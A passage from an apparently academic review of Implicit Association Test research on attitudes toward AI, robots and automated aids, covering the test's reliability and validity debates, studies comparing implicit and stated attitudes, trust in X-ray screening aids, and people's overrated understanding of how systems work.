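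The stable part of the score seems to last. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) cites a study of more than 3,000 medical students who took the race IAT three times over six years. Their scores from different sittings correlated at .37 to .40, and the correlation was no lower for the sittings furthest apart. Greenwald and colleagues likewise find that retests after long gaps agree about as well as retests within two days. Greenwald, the test's best-known defender, and Schimmack, one of its harshest critics, therefore agree that much of the change from one sitting to the next is noise, not a real change of attitude.

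### Do scores predict behaviour?

The main reviews disagree about how well Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores predict behaviour, and the estimates have fallen over time. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald and three colleagues, covered 122 reports on many topics and found an average correlation of .27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physical responses. Self-reports had a higher average correlation, .36, but were less useful on socially sensitive topics. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, covered only race and ethnicity. On his website, Replication Index, Schimmack gives its average as .15 and the average from Kurdi and colleagues' later review as .10.

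If IAT scores and a behaviour both follow bell curves and correlate at .10, about 53% of people who score above the median on the IAT will also be above the median on the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance. At .27, the figure is about 59%. In *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, part of a later exchange with Greenwald, Oswald's team concluded that on every analysis IAT scores are "not good predictors" of discrimination.

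Kurdi and colleagues, who include Greenwald, reviewed 217 reports with 36,071 participants and attribute much of the weak link between the IAT and behaviour to poor studies. Some researchers paired attitudes with behaviour that had little to do with them, such as racial attitudes with tobacco use. The average correlation was .37 for 13 results from studies that used the standard IAT, matched it closely to the behaviour and met three other conditions, but only .02 for six results at the other extreme. The IAT also helped predict behaviour beyond self-reports, with a unique contribution of .14. Schimmack replies that this amounts to about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and only after a correction for random error in the test.

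Greenwald and colleagues also argue that small effects can add up over many people and occasions. They can, but a correlation alone doesn't show that the attitude caused the behaviour. The figure of .37 is encouraging, but it is based on very few results, and Kurdi and colleagues themselves found that most studies were far too small.

In their review, the IAT predicted behaviour better when the behaviour was also a comparison between two categories. An IAT on AI and humans should therefore predict behaviour better in a study where people choose between an automated adviser and a human one than in a study of reliance on a single X-ray aid. These reviews mainly concern how people treat other people, so evidence about machines has to come from studies of trust in machines.

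### Whose associations are they?

Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, argued that the IAT measures the associations people have encountered in their environment rather than what they personally think. In their studies, IAT scores did not correlate with stated attitudes, and stated attitudes predicted behaviour when the IAT did not. Exposing participants to new pairings changed their IAT scores but not their stated attitudes. On this view, someone who has read hundreds of articles about AI taking jobs might be slow to pair AI with good words even if she disagrees with every article.

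Later evidence weakens part of their case. Their first two samples had only 43 and 28 students. Serenko and Turel cite a later average correlation of .24 between implicit and stated attitudes. In data that Schimmack reports, the correlation varies widely by topic, from .63 for politics to .31 for race and .13 for self-esteem. The effect of new pairings also fits the associative-propositional model described earlier. An attitude someone has absorbed from her surroundings may still affect how she reacts.

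But culture may still affect scores. In a preprint on Replication Index, Schimmack and Alicia Howard report that African Americans average close to zero on the race IAT but show positive attitudes toward their own group when several other implicit tests are combined. They suggest that the IAT activates cultural stereotypes. One remedy is a "personalized" IAT, which replaces the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". These labels could also help in a test about AI, where familiar stories about dangerous machines might affect the result.

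### Can people predict their own scores?

If people can predict their IAT scores, the test is not revealing something hidden from them. The main evidence that they can comes from the psychologist Adam Hahn and his colleagues, and includes the studies of social groups and baked goods described earlier. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (2022), Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn asked people to predict their results on five IATs about gender stereotypes. Their predictions were more accurate than those made by randomly chosen other people and those based on the typical pattern of scores, so they were not relying only on common knowledge.

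The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people merely infer these attitudes from their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that participants made their predictions before taking the test, so they had no test behaviour to infer from. But they could draw on years of other behaviour and opinions, and the experiments that created new attitudes suggest that people do make such inferences.

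Ratliff and Smith, who defend the IAT, argue in a passage quoted by Replication Index that many people are surprised by their results, which would be hard to explain if the test only measured what they would say about themselves. But surprise is poor evidence of a hidden attitude, because a noisy test will sometimes surprise even people who know themselves perfectly. Someone might also know that she reacts less warmly to AI than to humans and still be surprised when a website labels this "moderate".

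### Is it more than a noisy questionnaire?

Schimmack's most basic criticism is that the IAT measures the same attitudes as a questionnaire, only less accurately. He used statistical models to estimate what several tests of the same attitude have in common, and concluded that only about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial attitudes. Once he removed measurement error, implicit and stated attitudes were almost the same in his models.

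Greenwald and colleagues' figure of 50% stable variation doesn't contradict this, because some of that stability may come from something other than attitudes, such as some people being consistently better at switching between tasks. The medical students' IAT scores correlated with each other at about .40 but with their stated attitudes at only about .20. Schimmack attributes the difference to features of the test itself, but it could also reflect implicit attitudes that are separate from stated ones. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

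In one of two replies, *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment* (2021), Vianello and Bar-Anan modelled the same data with different assumptions. In their model the implicit measure predicted people's past voting (.66) much better than stated attitudes did (.10). In Schimmack's model the figures were .11 and .71. Schimmack says his model is simpler and fits the data better. Vianello and Bar-Anan say theirs has a better basis in theory, though they agree that researchers have not finished validating the test. Because the result depends so much on the model, the data don't establish that a separate implicit attitude exists.

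In *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021), Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham argue that the test could measure automatic responses even if those responses come from the same attitude that people report. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the more exciting claim that the IAT reveals a second attitude. Greenwald and colleagues are similarly modest in their guide, saying only that researchers presume the test measures the strength of associations. The 29 experts who rated the guide's recommendations mostly agreed with them, but they were judging how to run an IAT rather than what it measures, and 19 were already known to favour the test.

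If Schimmack is right, a person who praises AI on a questionnaire but gets a positive D on Fietta and colleagues' test does not necessarily have a hidden dislike of it. The test may be noisy, or she may like AI but like humans more.

### What a score supports

The chance error in a group's average shrinks as the group grows. If 829 people average 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.40, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03 either way. A researcher could say with confidence that these people, on average, sorted faster when AI shared a key with bad words, and could reasonably infer that they preferred humans to the kinds of AI in the pictures. She could also compare their average with another group's on the same test. She could not say that they disliked AI or would reject its advice, and a larger sample would not correct errors caused by pictures that are hard to sort. If she tested people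 before and after a month with an automated aid, she would need a comparison group, because first scores tend to be more extreme than later ones.

One person's score supports much weaker conclusions. With a reliability of .50, the best estimate of a person's stable score is halfway between their result and their group's average. If the group averaged 0.10, someone who scored 0.375 would have an estimated stable score of about 0.24, with a wide margin of error. This is weak evidence that the person leans towards humans, and an airport that rejected a job applicant because of such a score would be acting on noise at least as much as on the applicant's attitude.

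## Do implicit and stated attitudes toward machines agree?

Fietta and colleagues, whose test of AI against humans was the main example above, also asked their participants what they thought of AI. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, between 29 December 2020 and 6 January 2021. Of the 1,139 participants, the researchers excluded 121 who did only the IAT, 50 who failed attention checks and 139 who pressed the keys so fast that their answers looked random. The remaining 829 were 35 years old on average. More than half lived in North America, and about a quarter worked in AI. Each received 10 US cents, which gave them little incentive to concentrate.

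After the IAT, participants answered a questionnaire. The researchers compared the D scores from the IAT with answers to one item, which asked for people's opinion of AI on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). About 70% chose 4 or 5, and about 6% chose 1 or 2. But in the D scores, 77.1% of participants leaned towards humans and only 6.15% towards AI. Just 106 people were classified the same way on both measures, as favourable to AI, neutral or unfavourable.

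Fietta and colleagues attribute the difference to "unconscious and innate biases", but their study did not test whether anyone's reactions were unconscious or innate. Its results also don't show that most people secretly dislike AI.

### Do people secretly dislike AI?

Fietta and colleagues report how many people had each kind of mismatch, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction. The figures in brackets are the numbers expected if the two measures were unrelated.

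| Stated opinion of AI | IAT leans towards humans | IAT neutral | IAT leans towards AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 439 (450) | 107 (98) | 38 (36) | 584 |
| Neutral | 158 (150) | 26 (33) | 10 (12) | 194 |
| Negative | 42 (39) | 6 (9) | 3 (3) | 51 |

If the two measures were unrelated, about 13% of these people would fall in the same class on both by chance (.7045 × .0615 + .2340 × .1675 + .0625 × .7710 = .131). In the sample, 106 people (12.8%) did.

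That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the two measures divide people so differently that few could match regardless of how the measures ranked them. Of the 829 people, 102 would have matched if both measures had ranked everyone in the same order, and 139 if one order had been the reverse of the other.

The separate cells are a better guide, and they too are close to what chance would produce. IAT scores favoured humans for 75% of the people who praised AI, 81% of those who were neutral and 82% of those who criticised it. If praise for AI went with a hidden dislike, the first figure should be the highest, but it is the lowest. Fietta and colleagues do not report a correlation between the measures, but scoring each class as −1, 0 or 1 gives one of about .06 (95% confidence interval −.01 to .12). The full scores might have given a somewhat higher figure, since three broad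 classes lose information. On this evidence the two measures are unrelated or very weakly related, not opposed, so a screener's positive D score would hardly help predict whether she would praise or criticise AI.

Most people said they felt positive about AI but leaned away from it on the IAT. These results don't necessarily conflict, because only the IAT compared AI with humans. People who like AI but like humans more would produce both results.

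The pictures probably widened the gap between implicit and stated attitudes, because a person can think highly of AI as an aid and still dislike a picture of it replacing someone. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only AI that replaces people, and they recommend also testing AI that helps people. They also suggest asking how good it is to use AI rather than humans to deliver packages or drive a car. If they had asked that, many of the people who praised AI in general might have said openly that they preferred a human.

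A single-category IAT can measure attitudes towards robots without comparing them with humans. In *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, Yamaguchi (2025) used one in which 54 people sorted good words, bad words and pictures of 50 robot faces. They took 521 milliseconds on average when the faces shared a key with good words and 523 when the faces shared one with bad words. The error rates did not differ significantly either. Robot faces are not the same as AI, and single-category tests are less sensitive than standard IATs, so the test could have missed a mild dislike. The result still fits the idea that many positive D scores come from warmth towards humans.

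### What studies of robots found

Most of the other comparisons concern robots. Sanders, Schafer and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots*, gave people questionnaires and an IAT on humans and robots. Diana (2026), in *Interactional beings*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, reports that these participants leaned towards humans on the IAT, but that their scores did not correlate with what they said about robots. Diana's own study compared Dutch and Japanese participants. Lee and Yen (2022), in *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward Service Robots in the Hospitality Industry*, tested attitudes toward robots that serve customers. Koch's *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (2017) is a conference poster on a small study. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025), in the *Proceedings of the Human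 Factors and Ergonomics Society Annual Meeting*, compared two army scouts.

In the table, a positive correlation means that people who said more favourable things about machines also had more favourable implicit scores. Koch's result and the results for the army robots need separate comment.

| Study | Participants | What the IAT compared | Correlation with stated attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fietta and colleagues | 829 online workers | AI and humans doing the same jobs | About .06, calculated from the classes |
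| Diana, Dutch sample | 158 adults | Photographs of robots and human faces | .23 to .31 |
| Diana, Japanese sample | 162 adults | Photographs of robots and human faces | −.09 to −.03, not significant |
| Lee and Yen | 108 people | Robots and humans providing a service | Significant, so at least about .19 |
| *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* | 113 undergraduates | A tracked vehicle and a dog-like robot | −.09 and .05, not significant |
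| Koch | 53 people | Not stated in the abstract | Weak and negative |

The Leiden study is the most informative of these, because it found a link in one country and none in the other. Participants answered 14 questions about robots, such as whether they would feel nervous operating one in front of other people. They then took the IAT, with photographs of robots on sale at the time. Diana put the questionnaire first so the photographs would not influence the answers. The average D score was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, a weak preference for humans by Project Implicit's cut-offs. The two nationalities did not differ significantly.

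All three parts of the questionnaire correlated with the IAT among the Dutch, but none did among the Japanese. On questions about interacting with robots, the correlations (.31 for the Dutch and −.07 for the Japanese) are more than three standard errors apart, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The Japanese answers were about as consistent as the Dutch ones, so careless answering doesn't explain it.

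Diana offers several explanations. Japan regards itself as a robot-friendly country, so Japanese participants may have felt some pressure to speak well of robots. They may also have been thinking of a different sort of robot from those in the photographs. Or they may have had more memories to think through before answering, because they had met more robots. The Dutch may have answered more spontaneously, and spontaneous answers tend to agree better with implicit measures.

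All three explanations are plausible, but the study can't distinguish between them. Diana also recruited the two groups through different websites and excluded 210 of the 389 Japanese recruits for incomplete data, compared with 60 of the 280 Dutch, so the remaining participants may have differed in ways unrelated to culture.

Participants took a second IAT with computer-drawn human figures in place of robots. Scores on this test did not correlate with the questionnaire in either country, which is less surprising because the questions were about robots.

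The military study has a more serious mismatch of this kind. Its IAT compared a tracked ground vehicle with Spot, a four-legged, doglike robot. The students averaged 877 milliseconds when Spot shared a key with good words and 939 when it shared one with bad words, so they preferred Spot. But the questionnaires asked how they felt about robots in general and about robots having power. Someone who loves all robots and someone who loathes them all could both get a D of zero on this IAT. There was therefore little reason to expect the IAT and the questionnaires to correlate, and the lack of a correlation doesn't show that the IAT uncovered attitudes the students had failed to report. The researchers suggest that the students knew too little about battlefield robots to have firm opinions, and that the preference for Spot may simply reflect a fondness for dogs.

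Koch's result is also hard to interpret because the abstract gives neither the direction of the scoring nor the size of the correlation. If a high IAT score meant a preference for humans and a high questionnaire score meant liking robots, a negative correlation would mean that the two measures agreed. In a sample of 53, any correlation between about −.27 and .27 is compatible with no relationship, so a "weak" one doesn't show whether the two are related.

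Crawford and colleagues also used an IAT on automated systems and humans in *Generalised anxiety disorder and depression on implicit and explicit trust tendencies*, testing 184 British university students in December 2019 and January 2020. They examined whether anxiety and depression affect trust in automation, and they report differences between groups rather than a correlation between IAT scores and stated trust. Among students without depression, those with an anxiety disorder stated more trust in automated systems than those without one. The two conditions had little or no effect on average IAT scores. This is weak evidence that the two measures capture different things, because a noisy IAT could also have missed a real difference.

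### Why the correlations are so low

Studies of subjects other than machines also find weak correlations between implicit and stated attitudes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a nonsignificant correlation of .19 between implicit and stated measures of how strongly people associated a Dutch street language with migrants. The average of .24 that Serenko and Turel cite is not much higher.

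Measurement noise partly explains the low correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If an IAT has a reliability of .50 and a questionnaire one of .80, two measures of exactly the same attitude would correlate at about .63. If only 20% of the variation in IAT scores reflected the attitude, as Schimmack estimates for race, the highest expected correlation would be about .40. Diana's Dutch correlations are therefore consistent with considerable overlap between what people said and how they reacted. The correlations for the Japanese sample and for Fietta and colleagues' participants are probably too low for ordinary noise alone to explain. In Fietta and colleagues' study, the single broad question, the pictures of machines replacing workers and the payment of 10 cents may explain much of the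 rest.

Some of the disagreement may be real. *Judging Robot Ability* (2024), a study of how people form impressions of a robot's competence, reports that the same experience affected implicit and stated impressions differently. Once people had a strong first impression, they gave too much weight to signs of competence when they revised their stated view, but not when their implicit impression changed. Unexpected behaviour affected implicit impressions only when it was moderately common. If the same is true of X-ray aids, a screener who began with a poor opinion of the aid might soon say that it had improved after a few good finds, while her immediate reaction to it stayed much the same.

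Yamaguchi's experiments show that stated and implicit evaluations can agree fairly well about which robots are unpleasant, even if they agree poorly about which people dislike robots. The correlations above can't show this agreement because they compare people rather than robots. In the first experiment, 207 people rated how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with each robot. Their liking rose as faces became slightly more human, fell for faces that were nearly but not quite human, and rose again for the most human ones. This dip is known as the uncanny valley. Other participants then did timed tasks with 50 of the faces. In one task, a face flashed up before each good or bad word, and both the speed and the accuracy of responses to the words showed a similar dip. In the single-category IAT, the dip appeared only in the errors and not in the response times, which are what an IAT normally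 measures.

### Attitudes from before everyday chatbots

Most of these data were collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and chatbots became an everyday tool. Diana's thesis is from 2026, but its chapter on robots first appeared as a journal article in 2023. The nearest thing to a chatbot in Fietta and colleagues' pictures was a voice assistant. The military study and Yamaguchi's experiments were published in 2025, but both used pictures of robots. The 2026 paper on Dutch street language does include large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but it examines attitudes toward a way of speaking, not toward the models. Bossler and colleagues found 12 papers on implicit attitudes in information systems research, and only one was about AI.

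The averages from 2021 may no longer hold. In the associative model, repeated good or bad experiences slowly change an automatic evaluation, and many people have since had such experiences with AI almost daily. In Fietta and colleagues' study, participants who worked in AI were more favourable to it on both measures. Familiarity might have made them like AI more, but people who already like AI are also more likely to take a job in it, so a single survey can't show that using chatbots has made anyone's automatic evaluation more favourable.

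## Do implicit attitudes change how far people trust a system?

Implicit and stated attitudes toward machines are only loosely related, so a person's automatic reaction to machines could raise or lower her trust in a particular one without showing in what she says about machines in general. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues tested this in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, a 2013 experiment that is still the main evidence on the question.

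### The 2013 experiment

Participants first completed a six-statement questionnaire on their propensity to trust machines, which Merritt and colleagues used again in their later work on complacency. One statement, "For the most part, I distrust machines," is reverse-worded. Participants also took an IAT on automation, then screened X-ray images with an automated aid and reported how much they trusted it.

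The experimenters varied how many errors the aid made and how obvious they were, so that its performance was clearly good, ambiguous or clearly poor. An error is obvious if the aid clears a bag in which anyone can see a gun. If the gun lies edge-on beneath a laptop, the participant may never realise that the aid missed it, or may think that nobody could have found it.

Scores on the questionnaire and the IAT did not significantly correlate. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people trusted it more if they had a more favourable implicit attitude or a higher stated propensity to trust machines, and the two effects were additive. When the aid's errors were obvious, the two measures interacted, and people who scored high on both trusted it more.

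A regression equation shows the difference between the two patterns:

trust = a + b × propensity + c × implicit attitude + d × (propensity × implicit attitude)

In the additive pattern, d is zero or close to it, so a favourable implicit attitude adds about the same amount to everyone's trust, say 0.3 points on a five-point scale. In an interaction, d is not zero, so the amount added depends on the person's stated propensity to trust. A favourable implicit attitude might add 0.6 points for someone who says she trusts machines and nothing for someone who says she doesn't.

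There is a possible explanation for the interaction. A screener who sees the aid miss a clearly visible gun has good reason to trust it less. If she both believes in machines and reacts warmly to them, she may excuse the miss as a fluke, but if either her opinion or her reaction is unfavourable, she is less inclined to excuse it. This explanation comes after the fact, though, and interactions are hard to estimate. If an IAT has a reliability of .50, a questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and the two are uncorrelated, the product of their scores has a reliability of only about .40. Detecting an interaction with such a noisy measure takes many participants, and a small study that does detect one has probably overestimated it. The additive result is simpler and fits better with what other researchers expected.

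### Why ambiguity should matter

Lee and See expected general tendencies to matter most in ambiguous situations, and a simple calculation illustrates why. Suppose one screener expects the aid to be right on 90% of bags and another expects 70%, and each holds her view about as firmly as if she had already watched the aid judge ten bags. They then watch it judge 40 more, and it gets 32 right. If they see every outcome, the first screener should now estimate its accuracy at 82% ((9 + 32) ÷ 50) and the second at 78%, which narrows the gap between them from 20 points to four. If they learn the outcome for only five of the 40 bags, and the aid was right on four of those, their estimates should be 87% and 73%, so most of the gap remains.

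People may also interpret unclear cases to fit what they already feel. If each screener assumes that the aid did as well on the other 35 bags as she had expected, their estimates come out at 89% and 71%, a gap of 18 points, and both think they have evidence from 40 bags. Research on racial bias suggests that automatic reactions can have a similar effect. Joshua Correll and colleagues report that white observers more readily take an ambiguous object for a gun when a black man is holding it than when a white man is, even when they are trying to be accurate.

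So far the argument applies equally to stated and implicit attitudes, and in the experiment both predicted trust when the aid's performance was ambiguous. The associative-propositional model adds a reason to expect automatic reactions in particular to have more influence in these cases. In that model, people reject an automatic reaction when it conflicts with something they believe. When the aid plainly misses something, the screener believes it has made an error, which conflicts with her warm feeling about it. An unclear result creates no such conflict, so she can accept the feeling as a judgement of the aid.

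How much the effect matters therefore depends on how often users find out whether a system was right. The effect of an implicit attitude may fade with experience, as that of propensity does. But airport screeners get so little feedback on missed weapons that, even after years of work, they may be in much the same position as the participants who saw ambiguous performance.

### Do users know why they trust?

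Merritt and colleagues suggest that researchers may need both implicit and explicit measures to find out why people trust a system, since users may not be able to report their reasons accurately. They appear to reason that an attitude affected people's trust but was unrelated to what people said about themselves, so people may have been unaware of its influence.

The last step does not follow from the other two. Suppose the experimenters had also recorded how well each participant slept, and found that rested people trusted the aid more. Sleep would probably not have correlated with stated propensity to trust machines, but that wouldn't show that participants didn't know how they had slept, because the questionnaire didn't cover sleep. In the same way, a person may know that she reacts warmly to automation even though six statements about trusting machines don't measure that reaction.

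Gawronski (2019) explains why this mistake is so common. A questionnaire works only if people are aware of the attitude it asks about, whereas an implicit measure works whether they are aware of it or not. Researchers often treat this difference as evidence that people are unaware. Gawronski also points out that this habit belongs to researchers who follow the ideas behind the IAT, which emphasise unawareness. Researchers who follow the ideas behind evaluative priming describe automatic attitudes as unintended and hard to control, without saying that people are unaware of them. If Merritt and colleagues had found the same result with a priming task, they might well have interpreted it differently.

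Some people notice their attitudes while they take the test. Monteith and colleagues found in 2001 that about 60% of American participants could report how their attitudes had affected their performance on an IAT about race. An IAT about automation might reveal less to participants, since fewer people have thought about their attitudes toward it. But a participant who keeps slowing down or making mistakes when automation shares a key with good words could infer that they have a negative attitude toward automation.

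A more plausible claim is that people know about the attitude but not its effect on their trust. To test this, researchers would have to compare people's explanations of their trust with what influenced it. They could ask participants after the task how much their trust depended on the aid's accuracy, their general opinion of machines and their immediate feeling about automation, then check whether the answers matched the regression weights. Neither a correlation between the IAT and trust nor the lack of one between the IAT and the questionnaire can show whether people recognise the effect. Merritt and colleagues reasonably wrote only that users "may not" be able to report their reasons, though their paper's title suggests a stronger claim.

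### Other explanations of the result

Measurement error is an obvious possible explanation. As Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) point out, an implicit measure has to be reliable to predict behaviour well, and unreliability also weakens its correlation with a questionnaire. People may have only one attitude toward machines, which the IAT and the questionnaire both measure badly.

But noise would also weaken the link between the IAT and trust, which Merritt and colleagues did find. If there were only one attitude, it might correlate at .50 with trust in the aid and account for 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores but only 20% of the variation in IAT scores, which is Schimmack's estimate for race. The two measures would then correlate at .40, which even a fairly small experiment would usually detect. In a regression that included both, the standardised weights would be about .43 for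 the questionnaire and .05 for the IAT, and few experiments are large enough to detect a weight of .05. Unless the published result is a fluke, it therefore counts against the idea that the IAT is just a worse version of the questionnaire. The two measures may still overlap in part, because a real correlation can miss significance.

Another explanation is that the questionnaire and the IAT measured attitudes toward different things. The questionnaire measured trust in machines, while a standard IAT compares liking for two categories. Yamaguchi observes that if one of those categories is humans, the whole effect could come from attitudes toward humans. Karl MacDorman and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2009, noting that some people regard humans as a threat, for instance to the climate, and so might look favourable to robots by comparison. Similarly, a screener who thinks poorly of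 human judgement could score as favourable to machines on such a test, and also trust the aid more because she doubts that she or her colleagues would do any better.

The IAT may measure a general liking for automation rather than trust. If so, one direct question ("How much do you like automated systems?") might predict trust just as well. The experiment would have been more informative if the questionnaire had also measured liking, using the same two categories and the same words as the IAT.

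The pictures or words in the test may also bring to mind something other than automation. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, for example, measured implicit attitudes with ten silhouettes of humans and ten of robots. Someone might react to a robot's silhouette because of films, or because it looks like a person, and neither has much to do with software that marks knives. The name of a category can matter too. *Call It Robot*, a set of four experiments on self-service machines, used two IATs to test whether people associate "robot" with agency, the capacity to act on one's own, more than they do "automatic machine". It hypothesized that customers would judge a failed service less harshly if the machine had been called a robot. If the name has these effects, an IAT labelled "robots" and one labelled "automation" could give the same person different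 scores, and could predict different reactions when the aid makes a mistake.

If measurement error explains the missing correlation between the two measures, a longer IAT or repeated sittings should raise it. If the measures assess attitudes toward different objects, a better-matched questionnaire should raise it. If neither change helped and the IAT still predicted trust, the case for a separate implicit influence would be much stronger.

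### Does reliance follow?

Merritt and colleagues found effects on participants' self-reported trust. These findings do not show that people with favourable implicit attitudes followed the aid more often, or that they followed it when they shouldn't have.

Other studies give reason for doubt. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) found that users' personality and general dispositions predicted their trust in an automated aid for medical screening but did not significantly predict whether they used it. Hass measured these characteristics by questionnaire, so the result does not apply directly to implicit attitudes, but it does show that a predictor of trust need not predict use. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which students interviewed about AI described it as prone to invented facts, shallow reasoning and bad mathematics but relied on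 it heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

Even if the 2013 experiment's findings hold, implicit attitudes could have very little effect on reliance. If implicit attitudes correlate with trust at .20, trust correlates with reliance at .30, and implicit attitudes affect reliance only through trust, then implicit attitudes will correlate with reliance at .20 × .30, or .06. An experiment would need roughly 2,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

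Automatic reactions might instead affect reliance directly. In the X-ray experiments on mood and on two advisors, Merritt and colleagues found that liking predicted reliance mainly in the early stages. A screener in a hurry may follow the aid because it feels right, before she has decided how far she trusts it. Implicit attitudes would then matter more for reliance than their effect on trust suggests, but those experiments measured liking by asking people, not with an IAT.

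### What later studies add

In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, Volante and colleagues (2016) also gave participants an IAT on trust in humans and robots. Participants then dealt with three robots that differed in appearance, each of which could behave reliably or unreliably, and chose one to work with in a final trial. On the IAT, participants showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human. On two questionnaires, trust varied with the robot's reliability and with whether participants had chosen the robot themselves. Volante and colleagues concluded that reliability remained a dominant influence on trust.

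This fits other research on robots, where performance matters more than the user's disposition. It does not show whether implicit attitudes matter, because a group can be wary of robots on average without its warier members trusting a particular robot any less. But the experiment suggests a limit to their influence, since the robot's behaviour made a clear difference to what people said about it, whatever their first reactions were.

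Lee and Yen went beyond trust and asked people whether they intended to use service robots. Scores on the robot IAT correlated significantly with this intention and with how innovative people considered the technology. Implicit and stated attitudes were also correlated in this study, so the link with intention may come entirely from what the two attitudes share. To show that the IAT adds something, a study would need to find that it predicts intention among people with the same stated attitude, as it predicted trust in the 2013 experiment. People's intention to use a hotel robot could also easily change when the time comes, for example if there is a queue at the front desk.

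An experiment at the University of Clermont-Auvergne in France did measure behaviour. Thirty-seven students saw the word "human" or "robot" for half a second and then decided whether another word named an emotion. Earlier research had found that people attribute feelings such as guilt more readily to their own group than to outsiders, but attribute feelings such as anger to both. The experimenters therefore measured how much longer each student took to recognise words like "guilt" after "robot" than after "human". They interpreted a longer delay as a sign that the student saw robots as less like people.

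Each student later met NAO, a small humanoid robot, and was alone with it when it was time to switch it off. The robot begged them not to and said it was afraid it would not wake up again. Twenty-three students switched it off and 14 did not. Students with a longer delay were significantly more likely to switch it off. Their answers to a questionnaire on attitudes toward robots did not significantly predict what they did. The experimenters concluded that the implicit measure was the better predictor.

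The difference between the two measures was small, however. The questionnaire classified 62% of the students correctly, about the same as guessing that every student would switch the robot off. The implicit measure classified 68% correctly, which is only two more students. Together they classified 78% correctly, but on the same data used to fit the model, which inflates the figure. The implicit and stated measures also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about .57, so the experiment does not support the idea that they are independent. Sparing a robot is different from trusting it. A screener might hesitate to switch off a machine that pleaded with her and still not trust it to detect a knife.

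Research on chatbots has used "implicit" in yet another sense. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people for metaphors for AI and inferred from their answers how warm, competent and humanlike they perceived it to be. The researchers tested whether these perceptions helped explain trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, controlling for demographics, how often people used AI and the type of metaphor they chose. People don't rate AI directly in this method, but they have time to think about their metaphor, so it doesn't isolate an automatic reaction.

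No replication of the 2013 experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. The method has not spread much either. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed research up to June 2020 and catalogued thirty measures, from questionnaires to heart rate, but did not list the IAT. *Specialty Grand Challenge Article- Social Neuroergonomics*, a 2021 article on the study of the brain in social settings at work, described a lack of reliable implicit measures that predict how people and machines will work together. In September 2025, *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* still listed the relationship between implicit attitudes and trust in automation as a subject for future research.

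Implicit attitudes may well affect trust when people cannot easily judge a system's performance, but the evidence comes from a single experiment. In Kurdi and colleagues' review of behaviour toward other people, the IAT's contribution beyond self-reports averaged .14. If its contribution to trust in an aid is about the same, a replication would need about 400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more to test the interaction. With little extra work, researchers could also record whether each participant followed the aid on each bag, and ask participants at the end why they had trusted it.

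## How well do people understand the systems they trust?

If asked why they trusted an automated aid, some people would probably say that they understood how it worked. There is good reason to doubt this answer, because people tend to overrate their understanding even of objects they use every day. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

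*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta).

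One reason may be that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English blurs the two. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. The screener knows how to call up the aid's marks, enlarge the image and clear a bag, so she may feel that she knows how the aid finds a knife. If she had to write down the steps between the X-ray image and the mark, she might not get beyond "it looks for knife shapes".

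The screener may lower her rating without having found a particular gap in her knowledge. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Failing to explain a zipper might therefore make her more modest about how well she understands the aid, even though she would have learned nothing about it.

### Why doctors seem easier to understand

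Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021) that medical algorithms seem like black boxes partly because people overestimate how well they understand the way a doctor reaches a diagnosis, which makes the algorithm look opaque by comparison.

Participants in their first experiment rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, tried to explain the steps, and then rated their understanding again. According to Cadario (2020), a poster on an earlier version of the research, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. The gap therefore shrank from 1.09 points to 0.69, which suggests that the illusion accounted for at least a third of the original gap. Some of the remaining gap may be justified,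 since most people have looked at a mole and wondered about it, and can imagine a doctor doing the same with more skill.

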